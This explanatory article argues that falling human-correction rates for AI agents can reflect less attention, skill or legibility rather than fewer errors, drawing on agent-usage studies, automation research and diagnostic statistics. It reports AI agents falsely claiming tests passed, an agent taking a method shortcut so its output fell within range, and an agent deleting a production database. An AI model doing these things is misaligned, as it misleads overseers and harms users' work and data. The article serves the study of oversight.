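# Why falling human-correction rates can signal reduced legibility rather than improved safety

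## What is a human-correction rate, and why is it read as a sign of safety?

The human-correction rate is the share of an AI system's outputs or actions that a person changes, rejects or interrupts. It is easy to collect because a product's ordinary logs can show when a user stops the system, undoes its work or asks for another attempt. People naturally read a falling rate as a sign that the system makes fewer mistakes and needs less watching, but the rate also falls when people notice fewer of the mistakes, since they correct only the ones they notice.

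The consultancy VirtusLab uses the absence of human correction as a measure of performance. Its *Agent Autonomy Score* is the percentage of tasks that an agent completes without any human intervention, from assignment until the finished code joins the shared project. (An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as editing files or running commands, over many steps.) If a developer answers even one clarifying question, the task does not count. An agent that asks when its instructions are unclear will therefore score worse than one that guesses, as long as nobody objects to the guess.

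### Fewer interventions in Claude Code

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a case of falling corrections. The study covered millions of interactions with AI agents, many of them in Anthropic's own coding agent, Claude Code. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on the staff's most challenging tasks doubled. Anthropic concluded that people were granting the agent more autonomy and, at least inside the company, getting better results with fewer interventions.

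The study also compared newer and more experienced users of Claude Code. By default the agent asks permission before each action, but users can switch on full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work after a user's message. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it.

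These findings are good evidence for the favourable reading. Experienced users' interruptions nearly doubled as auto-approval went up, when they should have fallen if those users had simply stopped paying attention. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners vet each action before it happens and so have little to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and approving every action is a poor substitute. The clarifying questions fit this account too, because a person doesn't need to intervene when the agent raises a doubt itself. Software also suits this way of working, since people can run, test and review code before release. The success rate also went up, which is hard to explain by inattention alone.

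The study does not count the errors that people accepted. Its success figures could fill that gap only if the grader, Claude, caught what users had missed. Claude sorted the internal sessions into four levels of complexity and judged whether each task had succeeded. Anthropic checked Claude's classifications against internal data where possible, but privacy constraints kept its researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. An error that both the user and Claude missed would be recorded as a success without an intervention, so the data could not distinguish such errors from real improvement.

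A follow-up study shows how much the measured success rate depends on the grading. For Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a classifier read the transcripts of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and judged whether each person had achieved their goal. A success counted as "verified" only if there was also at least one hard signal, such as passing tests, committed code or the user's explicit confirmation. Among users whom the classifier rated intermediate or better, 91–92% of sessions were at least partial successes, but only 28–33% were verified successes. Part of the gap exists because only the first figure includes partial successes, but many sessions still looked successful to the classifier without firmer evidence to confirm it.

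The same study treated a user's confirmation as evidence of success and pushback as evidence of failure. This is reasonable for judging a single session, but it makes the success rate a poor check on the correction rate, because a user who misses an error and says nothing improves both. If the February grader used similar cues, the doubling of success and the fall in interventions partly measured the same thing. The researchers also could not see what happened to the code after the session ended.

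Two other problems weaken the link between the findings. The fall from 5.4 to 3.3 is a per-session figure for Anthropic's staff over time, while the rise in interruptions is a per-turn figure comparing users with different amounts of experience. The staff may have kept watch as experienced users seem to, but the data on users can't show that they did. The tasks may also differ. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, as Anthropic notes, and harder tasks call for more human input. The mix of work also changed over time, which may itself have affected how often people stepped in. In the follow-up study, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% in October 2025 to 19% in April 2026.

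The agent's questions look less dependable in other data. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. Anthropic had found that the agent asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it.

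### Corrections, rejections, interruptions and approvals

People who report a correction rate may be counting different events. Baumann and colleagues use "correction" narrowly, for a message in which the user supplies missing information or redirects the approach. In a rejection, the user explicitly undoes or refuses the work. In a failure report, the user says the result is broken. An interruption happens while the agent is still working. The human-correction rate includes all four, because in each case the user refuses to let the work stand.

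A human-correction rate can change by a factor of ten depending on which events count as corrections. In the SWE-chat data, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back after it had finished in 45.7%. Counting only interruptions would suggest that people rarely need to stop the agent, even though they objected in about half of turns when pushback is included.

Interruptions are also a poor measure of errors. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In the largest group, 32%, users provided missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, hanging or excessive, and in 7% the user had received enough help to continue alone. Users would interrupt a faster agent less often, even if it were no more accurate.

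Approval is the opposite of a correction, but it is weaker evidence that an action was right than it seems. A person may approve an action after careful study or click through the prompt without reading it, and with full auto-approval nobody decides on the individual action. Silence is even more ambiguous. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) builds simulated users from recorded coding sessions and infers what a person wanted partly from outcomes the person implicitly accepted. This is reasonable for predicting how someone will reply to a new agent, but it would fail as a way of counting errors because every unnoticed mistake would count as something the user wanted.

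Baumann and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with accepted code. Where the agent wrote virtually all the committed code, 65.0% of the lines it produced survived into the final version, compared with 55.9% where human and agent wrote the code together. They note that the higher figure may reflect better-targeted output or less scrutiny. There is some reason to suspect less scrutiny, because an automatic security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per thousand lines in the agent-written commits and 0.15 in the joint ones. However, the projects and people also differed, so the comparison does not settle which explanation is right.

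Some corrections never reach the logs. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 coding sessions and counted a breakdown only when a developer objected to it in the conversation. By that measure, breakdowns per user turn declined significantly between February 2025 and April 2026. The count excluded bugs that developers missed, small bugs they quietly fixed in the editor, and output they threw away without comment. The mix of sessions also shifted towards command-line use in the later months, and developers objected far less per turn there than in a code editor (0.051 breakdowns against 0.132).

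In their results, as the overall rate declined, a growing share of the remaining breakdowns involved inaccurate self-reporting. For instance, the agent falsely claimed that a test had passed or a feature worked. These are only the false reports that developers caught. There may well be others, because a report of success gives the reader a reason not to check.

### From an error to a correction

For an overseer to correct an error, the system must make one, and the overseer must look at the part of the work that contains it, understand that part well enough to judge it, notice that something is wrong, and act. Corrections become rarer if any of these steps happens less often, but the system has become more reliable only if it makes fewer errors.

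In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight requires people to know enough about what a system can and cannot do, observe its actions sufficiently, have meaningful control over its behaviour, and intervene in time when it fails. Intervention depends on the other three. They did part of their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory whose members test coding agents on ordinary research tasks. In the systems they observed, builders mostly provided ways to intervene, such as pause buttons and approval prompts, and did much less to help users understand what the agent had done.

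In one laboratory case, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The proper method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group. The agent instead used a single fly, whose speeds happened to be close to the group's, so the final numbers fell within the permitted range. Anyone checking only the output would have passed the work. The team found the shortcut when they reviewed the procedure. Whether it counts as an error depends on whether the standard applies to the method or only to the answer.

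In the other case, an agent labels each frame of a video according to whether a fly's leg is on the ground or in the air. To do this, it passes data between Python, which numbers items from zero, and MATLAB, which numbers them from one. If the agent overlooks the difference, every label moves by one frame. The code still runs without an error message and the plot looks plausible, so a scientist who knows exactly what the plot should show could study it and miss the mistake.

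Noticing a problem does not guarantee a correction either. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, classified 695 publicly reported incidents and separated those in which nobody intervened in time from those in which an intervention or a handover to a person failed. In one incident, a coding agent from Replit deleted a founder's production database, and the founder found out after the deletion was complete, when it was too late to interrupt it. Wang and colleagues argue that what a person can know, see, stop and undo depends heavily on how an organisation deploys the agent, not only on the underlying model. A change of settings can therefore change the correction rate while the model stays the same.

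The error rate is the share of outputs that are wrong by the best available standard, whether or not anyone notices. The catch rate is the share of those wrong outputs that overseers notice. A missed error is a wrong output that an overseer accepts. A false correction occurs when a person changes or rejects an output that was right, so a high correction rate does not necessarily mean that many outputs were wrong. Estimating the error rate requires evidence beyond the corrections, such as an audit, which is a slower and more thorough second check of a random sample of work, including work already accepted. An organisation can estimate the catch rate with planted errors, which are known mistakes it puts into the work to see whether overseers find them.

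Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had a Claude model assess 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It found failures in about 63% of them. In 79% of the failed conversations the user gave no overt sign of a problem, and in only 12% was the failure plainly visible from the user's reaction. This is partly because most of the conversations had only one user message, so there was no later message in which to complain. Among longer conversations, the share with no overt sign was 50%. Some of these users surely noticed the problem and left without mentioning it.

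Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the old questions to newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and the great majority of the remaining failures were again invisible. The lower failure rate is good evidence that the answers improved, but the high share of invisible failures is less informative because no user replied to the new answers.

### Legibility, attention and skill

Legibility is how easily a given overseer, with given time and tools, can follow an output well enough to judge whether it is right. It therefore makes little sense to call a piece of work legible without saying to whom. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) defines this formally. One model, the prover, writes solutions, and a weaker model, the verifier, checks them. The prover is legible to that verifier if the verifier accepts its correct solutions and rejects its incorrect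 ones, within stated limits. A stronger verifier might follow a prover that a weaker one could not.

Legibility is also separate from correctness. In the same experiments, the model at the start of training was easier to check than later versions but less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) uses one model to solve the problem and another to translate the solution into a form that a verifier can check. The "legibility tax" is the accuracy that a system can lose when a single model is trained for both correctness and legibility.

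How much time a reader has matters as much as who the reader is. Passi and Singh describe a system of five cooperating agents that answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages to reach an answer of two city names, and the raw log ran to 7,230 words. A patient reader could probably follow that log in an hour, but not in two minutes between other tasks. Tools can also make a system's work easier to check. In the fly laboratory, the lead researcher used a simple plot of the left and right leg positions, which should alternate when a fly walks. If they did not, he knew at a glance that something earlier had gone wrong.

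Attention is whether the overseer spends the available time and effort on the work. Even a perfectly clear change to a file doesn't help a person who approves it without reading it. Passi and Singh argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because people grow complacent when the work is nearly always right. In that case, people have stopped reading the output, though it may be as legible as before.

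An overseer's skill is their knowledge of the subject, the method and the ways the system tends to fail. Skill is easy to confuse with legibility because legibility depends on the reader. Legibility has fallen if the same reader finds the outputs harder to judge, while skill has fallen if the reader has become worse at judging the same outputs. Either change can lower the correction rate. In its follow-up study, Anthropic even treated corrections as a sign of skill, using a classifier that estimated expertise partly from whether the user tended to correct Claude or the reverse.

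That study also suggests why a low correction rate doesn't establish safety even when users are skilled. A typical prompt in a novice's session led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words. Experts were best able to judge the work, but they had roughly five times as much to read after each prompt.

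## How can corrections fall while errors do not?

The human-correction rate depends on four quantities, only one of which is how often the system is wrong. Writing the rate as a formula makes it easier to see how corrections can halve while missed errors halve, stay level or triple.

### A formula for the correction rate

Take a batch of outputs, each either right or wrong. Let e be the error rate, d the catch rate and a the share of noticed errors that overseers act on. Corrections of real errors then make up e × d × a of all outputs. The other 1 − e of the outputs are right, but people change or reject a share f of those too, so false corrections make up (1 − e) × f of all outputs. The correction rate, c, is the sum:

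c = e·d·a + (1 − e)·f

Suppose 20% of outputs are wrong, and people notice 60% of the errors and correct 90% of those they notice. They also change 5% of the correct outputs. The correction rate is then 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 14.8%, and changes to correct outputs account for more than a quarter of it. Uncorrected errors, including those that people noticed but accepted, make up 0.2 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.9), or 9.2% of outputs.

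The formula is a simplification because an output can be partly wrong. A long pull request (a proposed change to a shared body of code) may contain several errors, and a reviewer may fix only one of them. The log would then record a correction even though the other errors remained.

Noticing an error and acting on it need separate terms because a log may record only one of them. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 experts to rate teaching videos, then showed them an AI system's scores, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts recorded how far they agreed with each AI score and could then revise their own rating. Given one planted error and one correct score, their agreement would rank the correct score higher about 77% of the time. But an expert who spotted a bad AI score had no need to revise their own rating, so a count of revisions alone would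 have missed the detection.

The false-correction term also includes corrections that have little to do with quality. For example, Anthropic found that in 5% of Claude Code interruptions, users had changed their requirements partway through a task.

The correction rate alone cannot determine the error rate. A correction rate of 6% could come from a system that makes no errors, if people needlessly change 6% of its outputs, or from a system that is always wrong, if people catch and correct 6% of its errors. Even if people correct every error they notice and never change a right output, the error rate could be anywhere from 6% to 100%, depending on how many errors they notice.

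Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain a correction that dates from 1978. A test's sensitivity, the share of ill people it detects, plays the role of d × a. Its false-positive rate plays the role of f. With both known, the equation can be solved for the quantity of interest:

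e = (c − f) / (d·a − f)

If people are as likely to change a right output as a wrong one, the correction rate contains no information about errors.

Edwards and colleagues apply the method to 225 pregnant participants in a health survey in East Africa, 12 of whom tested positive for HIV. Correction lowered the estimated prevalence from 5.3% to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, which was estimated from validation data on only 32 people without HIV. By these estimates, more than half of the positive results were false, because so few participants had HIV. The same can happen with an AI system that is usually right. If 2% of its outputs are wrong, and people catch half of those errors but needlessly change 2% of the right outputs, about two thirds of their corrections are false.

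### One correction rate, three error rates

A simpler example assumes that people make no false corrections and act on every error they notice (a = 1 and f = 0). At first, 200 of every 1,000 outputs are wrong and people catch 60% of them, which gives 120 corrections. Some months later, there are 60 corrections per 1,000 outputs. At least three explanations fit the new figure.

| State | Error rate | Catch rate | Corrections | Missed errors | Share of accepted outputs that are wrong |
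|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 20% | 60% | 120 | 80 | 9% |
| Fewer errors | 10% | 60% | 60 | 40 | 4% |
| Same errors, fewer caught | 20% | 30% | 60 | 140 | 15% |
| More errors, far fewer caught | 30% | 20% | 60 | 240 | 26% |

In every later state, people correct 60 outputs and accept 940. The correction log would look the same whether 4% or 26% of the accepted work was wrong.

In one translation study, the correction rate depended on who did the correcting. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, studied how people edit machine translations of research abstracts about language technology. One group were experts in that field, mostly editing translations of their own papers. The other was a mix of translators and linguists. The researchers annotated 24 machine translations that both groups had edited, so both groups started with the same errors.

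The experts changed 285 errors and left 68 untouched, while the translators changed 227 and left 131. The experts also made more edits to text already right, 132 compared with 75. Replacing the experts with the translators would therefore have reduced the total number of edits by 28% and nearly doubled the errors left untouched, with no change to the translation systems. In the formula, the experts had both a higher catch rate and a higher rate of false corrections.

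The groups were small, with 16 experts and four translators, and people editing their own papers have an unusual advantage. But subject knowledge is a plausible reason for the difference, since many of the errors involved technical terms. Minder and colleagues suggest two explanations for the translators' lighter editing. The translators may have followed the professional rule of making only necessary changes, which would lower f, or they may not have known enough to see the errors, which would lower d.

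Edit rates can be misleading when the editors differ. Across the full set of texts, the experts' edit score for DeepL, the best of the three translation systems, was 13.8, while the translators' score for eTranslation, the worst, was 10.6. Anyone comparing only those two figures would choose the worse system. The groups also edited partly different texts in the full set, which is another reason not to compare their raw scores.

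Edits can also leave errors unfixed or add new ones. The experts changed 30 errors without fixing them and introduced 33 new ones into correct text. The translators changed 33 without fixing them and introduced 26. The correction rate counts these edits the same as successful ones.

### When the easy errors disappear

The catch rate is an average over different kinds of errors, so it can fall even if every individual error is as easy to spot as before. Suppose a system makes 100 easy errors, of which people catch 90%, and 100 hard errors, of which they catch 10%. They correct 100 errors and miss another 100. Training then removes 90 of the easy errors and none of the hard ones. People now correct 19 errors and miss 91, so the catch rate falls from 50% to about 17%.

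People now catch nine of the ten remaining easy errors and ten of the 100 hard ones. Corrections fall from 100 to 19, but missed errors fall only from 100 to 91. The overall catch rate drops from 50% to 17%, although no single output became harder to follow and the reviewers are as good as before. The system has improved, making 110 errors instead of 200, but people would have corrected most of the errors it stopped making.

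If training had removed 90 of the hard errors instead, corrections would have fallen only from 100 to 91, while missed errors would have fallen from 100 to 19. Safety would have improved much more, with little change in the correction rate.

Medical researchers call this effect spectrum bias. A diagnostic test can perform differently at two clinics because they see different mixes of patients. In AI oversight, the catch rate can also fall because the mix of errors has changed, so a fall does not prove that outputs have become less legible. An investigator would have to compare errors of the same kind and difficulty over time to tell the two causes apart.

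### What can make the rate fall

Many changes can lower the correction rate. Some make the accepted work safer, others make it worse, and a few have little to do with the system.

| Cause | What moves in the formula | Effect on missed errors |
|---|---|---|
| The system does better work | e falls | Fewer |
| Outputs become less legible | d falls | More |
| Overseers pay less attention | d falls | More |
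| Overseers lose skill | d falls, and f may rise | More |
| Each reviewer has more to check | d falls | More |
| People give the system easier tasks | e falls, and d may rise | Fewer, though the system is no better |
| People make corrections earlier, in plans and prompts | e falls in the finished work | Fewer |
| Other AI systems make corrections first | e falls in the work that people see, and d may fall too | Depends on what the other systems catch |
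| People make fewer needless corrections | f falls | No change |

In the formula, legibility, attention, skill and workload all act through the catch rate, so a fall in corrections could come from a change in any of them or from a fall in *a*. A reviewer with a deadline may see a flaw and let it pass, and the log will look the same as if they had missed it.

Attention can fade within a single session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a test in which people approved or rejected an agent's commands, one of which was clearly dangerous. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Their rejections would have become rarer over the session even if the agent had proposed dangerous commands at a constant rate.

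The same test also shows that a drop in human corrections does not always mean a loss of oversight. In auto mode, an AI check decides on many commands that would otherwise need a person's approval. People blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 937, including all but six of the 143. If auto mode had screened the commands first and people had judged the rest as they did in the test, human rejections would have fallen from 143 to six, and the number of dangerous commands that got through would have fallen from 910 to 110. These figures leave out any harmless commands that auto mode might block.

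Corrections can also move to an earlier stage. Anthropic found that when Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason, in 35% of cases, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. A user who rejects a bad approach at that point does not need to reject the finished work later. But the user still supplied the judgement, so the lower correction rate would not show that the agent could have managed alone. A lower rate caused by a shift to easier tasks would not show this either.

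A drop in needless corrections is perhaps the easiest cause to overlook. Suppose people make 120 corrections, 30 that fix real errors and 90 that replace the agent's style with their own. If they become more tolerant of the agent's style and stop making 60 of the 90 style changes, the correction rate halves. They do less work but miss as many errors as before.

### How fewer errors can lead to fewer catches

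In practice the terms affect each other, though the examples so far have varied them independently. A lower error rate can lower the catch rate because it gives people less reason to check.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works this out for a reviewer who weighs the time spent checking against the cost of missed errors. Each draft contains at most one defect that matters. If a defect is there, the chance that the reviewer has not yet found it shrinks exponentially with the time spent looking. Another minute of checking is worthwhile only if the expected saving is greater than a minute. That saving depends on the chance that the draft still contains an unfound defect, so the reviewer stops once this chance has fallen to a fixed threshold:

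threshold = average time to find a defect ÷ (cost of a missed defect − cost of repairing a found one)

The threshold does not depend on the error rate. Suppose finding a defect takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it loses 600 minutes later. The threshold is then 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or 0.85%. A reviewer who knows the true error rate will let defects through in 0.85% of drafts whether the system is wrong 20% of the time or 10%. In 1,000 drafts, an improvement from 20% to 10% would reduce corrections from about 192 to 92, while missed errors stayed at eight or nine. The reviewer would save time, spending about 12 minutes on each draft instead of 16.

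The catch rate in this example falls from 96% to 92%. If the error rate dropped to 2%, the catch rate would be 58%. At error rates below 0.85%, the reviewer should stop checking altogether, because a check would use more resources than it saved. A falling catch rate can therefore be a sensible response to a better system, and missed errors don't increase as long as the reviewer's estimate of the error rate is accurate.

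Missed errors increase if the reviewer trusts the system too much. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are, but still does some checking, misses ten times as many. Lijo tested this with an AI model as the reviewer, checking figures in short briefs against company filings. When told that the drafter erred ten times less often than it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. This supports the prediction that over-trust leads to less checking and more missed errors, though human reviewers may behave differently. The AI reviewer also tended to check everything or nothing, where the theory predicts a gradual change. The exact result for missed errors also changes if the reviewer stops at the first defect found, in which case better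 systems let slightly more errors through.

Lijo's reviewer cares about the harm a missed error later causes, whoever bears it, but employees may not. When a system rarely fails, a reviewer who checks nothing will still nearly always turn in correct work. The Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call the resulting difficulty of getting employees to check the human-AI contracting paradox, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder*. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) states more exactly that if pay depends on accuracy, the payment needed to keep people checking rises in inverse proportion as the error rate falls.

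Suppose a reviewer must gain at least $1 on average to justify the effort of checking an output, and checking always finds an error if there is one. If the reviewer gets a bonus for correct work, checking earns them a bonus they would otherwise miss only when the system was wrong. The bonus must therefore be at least $10 per output to make checking worthwhile at an error rate of 10%, and at least $100 at an error rate of 1%. An employer who keeps the same bonus while the system improves should expect less effort from reviewers, though the effect is probably less stark in practice because some will check anyway out of pride in their work.

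A better system may also give people less practice. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models a workforce whose skill grows when people work on cases that the AI gets wrong and fades when they leave cases to the AI. If skill grows and fades at the same rate, people must work on 83% of cases themselves to keep their skill constant when the AI fails 20% of the time, and on 95% when it fails 5% of the time. These figures assume that people learn only from the AI's failures. If they learned just as much from checking correct outputs, the required share would be 50% at any failure rate. The model therefore gives a reason to expect some loss of skill as systems improve, but the size of that loss has to be measured.

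Finally, people tend to use a reliable system more. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency whose applications triple because AI makes them easier to produce, while better screening halves its error rate. Harmful approvals still rise by half. In the earlier example, suppose the 1,000 outputs become 3,000 and the error rate falls from 20% to 10%, with the catch rate still at 60%. The correction rate halves from 12% to 6%, but missed errors rise from 80 to 120.

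If the number of reviewers stays the same, the catch rate will probably fall, because each output now gets a third of the time. Under Lijo's assumption about how searching works, it would drop from 60% to about 26%. The correction rate would then be 2.6%, and people would miss about 221 errors. Anthropic saw signs of a similar limit on attention. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but in only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggested this was partly because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. *Flow-by-Flow* adds that inspectors are especially likely to miss rare errors, an effect that older research on automation has tested directly.

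### Why better legibility can raise the rate

If a team makes a system's work easier to follow without changing the system itself, people will catch more of its errors and the correction rate will rise. In the table of 1,000 outputs, raising the catch rate from 30% back to 60% doubles corrections from 60 to 120 and cuts missed errors from 140 to 80. A manager who used the correction rate as a safety score would conclude that safety had gotten worse.

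Lijo's model gives a similar result when the reviewer chooses how long to check. If a system is wrong 2% of the time and clearer sources cut the time it takes to find a defect from five minutes to two and a half, missed errors fall from 0.85% of drafts to 0.42%, while the correction rate rises from about 1.15% to 1.58%. Better legibility makes thorough checking quick enough to be worthwhile, whereas a more accurate system mostly saves the reviewer time.

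The recorded rate of a disease also depends on how hard hospitals look for it. Mohan, Guru and colleagues (2026), in *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury*, reviewed studies of blood clots in patients with severe head injuries who had received preventive drugs. The recorded clot rate ranged from 5.5% to 20.7%, depending on how intensively the hospitals searched. Some hospitals tested only when a patient's condition gave doctors a reason to, while one group of hospitals scanned patients twice a week. The patients and treatments also differed, so scanning does not explain the whole gap. But the hospitals with the lowest recorded rates were not necessarily the safest.

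### Verification bias

A team's existing records are unsuitable for measuring the catch rate because people examine the outputs they correct much more closely than those they accept. Medical researchers call this verification bias. In medicine, it arises when patients who test positive are more likely to have the definitive examination that shows whether the test was right.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example in which 500 patients have a scan for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100, and 75 of these have a biopsy, which confirms cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among patients who have a biopsy, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, an apparent sensitivity of 91%.

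The calculation leaves out most of the patients whose cancer the scan could have missed. A correction that Begg and Greenes published in 1983 takes the cancer rate among the biopsied patients in each group and applies it to the whole group. If two thirds of the biopsied patients with abnormal scans had cancer, about 67 of all 100 patients with abnormal scans probably did. If one in eight of the biopsied patients with normal scans had cancer, about 50 of all 400 patients with normal scans probably did. The scan detected about 67 of 117 cancers, a sensitivity of 57%.

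An AI system's correction log usually contains only the errors that reviewers caught, because nobody re-examines the outputs they accepted. The catch rate calculated from such a log is 100%, whatever the true rate is. Rechecking a small sample of accepted outputs helps little unless the team scales up the number of errors found to estimate the total across all accepted outputs. For example, with 60 corrections and 140 missed errors, rechecking a random 5% of accepted outputs would find about seven errors. Dividing 60 by 67 gives an apparent catch rate of 90%, but the true rate is 30%.

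Even the corrected estimate can be unstable, because it may rest on very few discoveries. In Cronin and Vickers's example, finding one cancer instead of two among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans would raise the estimated sensitivity from 77% to 87%. The method also assumes that only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. Teams that recheck accepted AI work often do so because something has gone wrong, which breaks the equivalent assumption. Scaling up from those cases would make the accepted work look worse than it is.

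Checking accepted work less rigorously than rejected work causes a different problem. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of scans for blood clots in the lungs in which only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the definitive test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on a lack of later evidence of a clot. Software teams do something similar when they study rejected code closely but count accepted code as correct until someone reports a bug. Unreported errors then make the reviewers look more reliable than they are.

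*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies record whether they discover each defect in AI-generated work during review, after review but before use, or once the work is in use. These records would reveal some of the errors that reviewers missed, but recent work would look better than older work because its defects have had less time to surface.

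## What do studies of older automation show about people who watch reliable machines?

Pilots, plant operators and radiologists worked with reliable machines long before AI agents existed, and researchers have measured how often these people miss the machines' failures. Much of this work studies a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in a paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits.

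### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that the more advanced an automatic system is, the more may depend on its human operator, and the less prepared that operator will be. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person. That person's job is mostly to check that the system is working and take over when it isn't.

Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An expert who has spent years monitoring an automated plant may be a beginner again by the time they have to take control. Takeovers also tend to happen when something unusual has gone wrong, which demands more skill than an ordinary shift. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on skills their operators had learned through manual control, which the next generation would not have. Operators also need to know what the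 process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who must take over suddenly, like the safety driver of a self-driving car, has no time to do so.

Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happened. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails.

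Companies install computers to make certain decisions faster, or with more information, than a person can. The operator therefore cannot check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring an impossible task. For the decisions to be legible enough to monitor in detail, the computer would have to use methods and work at a pace that the operator could follow, even if other methods were more efficient. Bainbridge added that good automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so that the readings stay normal until the process is beyond control.

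Bainbridge's paper concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training operators. In terms of the correction-rate formula, it gives three reasons why a low error rate might come with a low catch rate: people lose attention, they lose skill, and they cannot follow the machine. The paper draws on other people's studies and reports no new experiment, so it does not measure how large these effects are.

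### Watching a steady machine

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested how the reliability of an automated system affects the attention of people monitoring it. In four 30-minute sessions, 40 people flew a computer-simulated aircraft. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions but missed some. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either low or high, for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

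After about 20 minutes, people working with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed, which the researchers called complacency. But when monitoring was their only task, people detected malfunctions very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the routine was.

People in the experiment had no trouble seeing the failures when they had nothing else to do. Developers often supervise an AI agent while doing other work, and the result suggests that this work could lower the share of errors they catch even if the agent's output stayed equally clear. The experiment compared steady reliability with changing reliability, and the steady level could be low, so it does not show that people catch fewer failures as a machine becomes more reliable.

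### Rare errors

As a system improves, its errors become rarer. Psychologists have studied how rarity affects detection by asking people to search images for a target that is seldom there. In the best-known experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search pictures somewhat like airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues suggested that people give up each search sooner after a long run of correct "nothing here" answers.

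Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, offered a less worrying explanation, that people often see a rare target but answer too fast. They asked 20 young adults to look for tools among toys, clothes and other objects, and let half the participants press a key to reverse their previous answer. Without the key, misses rose from 10% when half the pictures contained a tool to 31% when 2% did. With the key, misses rose from 4% to 10%, an increase that was not statistically significant. Before their reversals were counted, people with the key had missed about as many tools as the others, so many had evidently noticed the tool and then corrected a hasty answer.

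In the formula's terms, these people had noticed the error but failed to act on it. The finding probably applies best to very quick decisions, since the average answer took under three seconds. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that it explained misses in radiology, where a reader typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. Someone clicking through an agent's approval prompts may decide at a speed closer to the volunteers' than to a radiologist's. A chance to reverse the answer would help only if the agent's action could still be undone.

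*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) later found a similar effect among experienced professionals at work. The researchers slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The hospital's 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 images in a single laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic.

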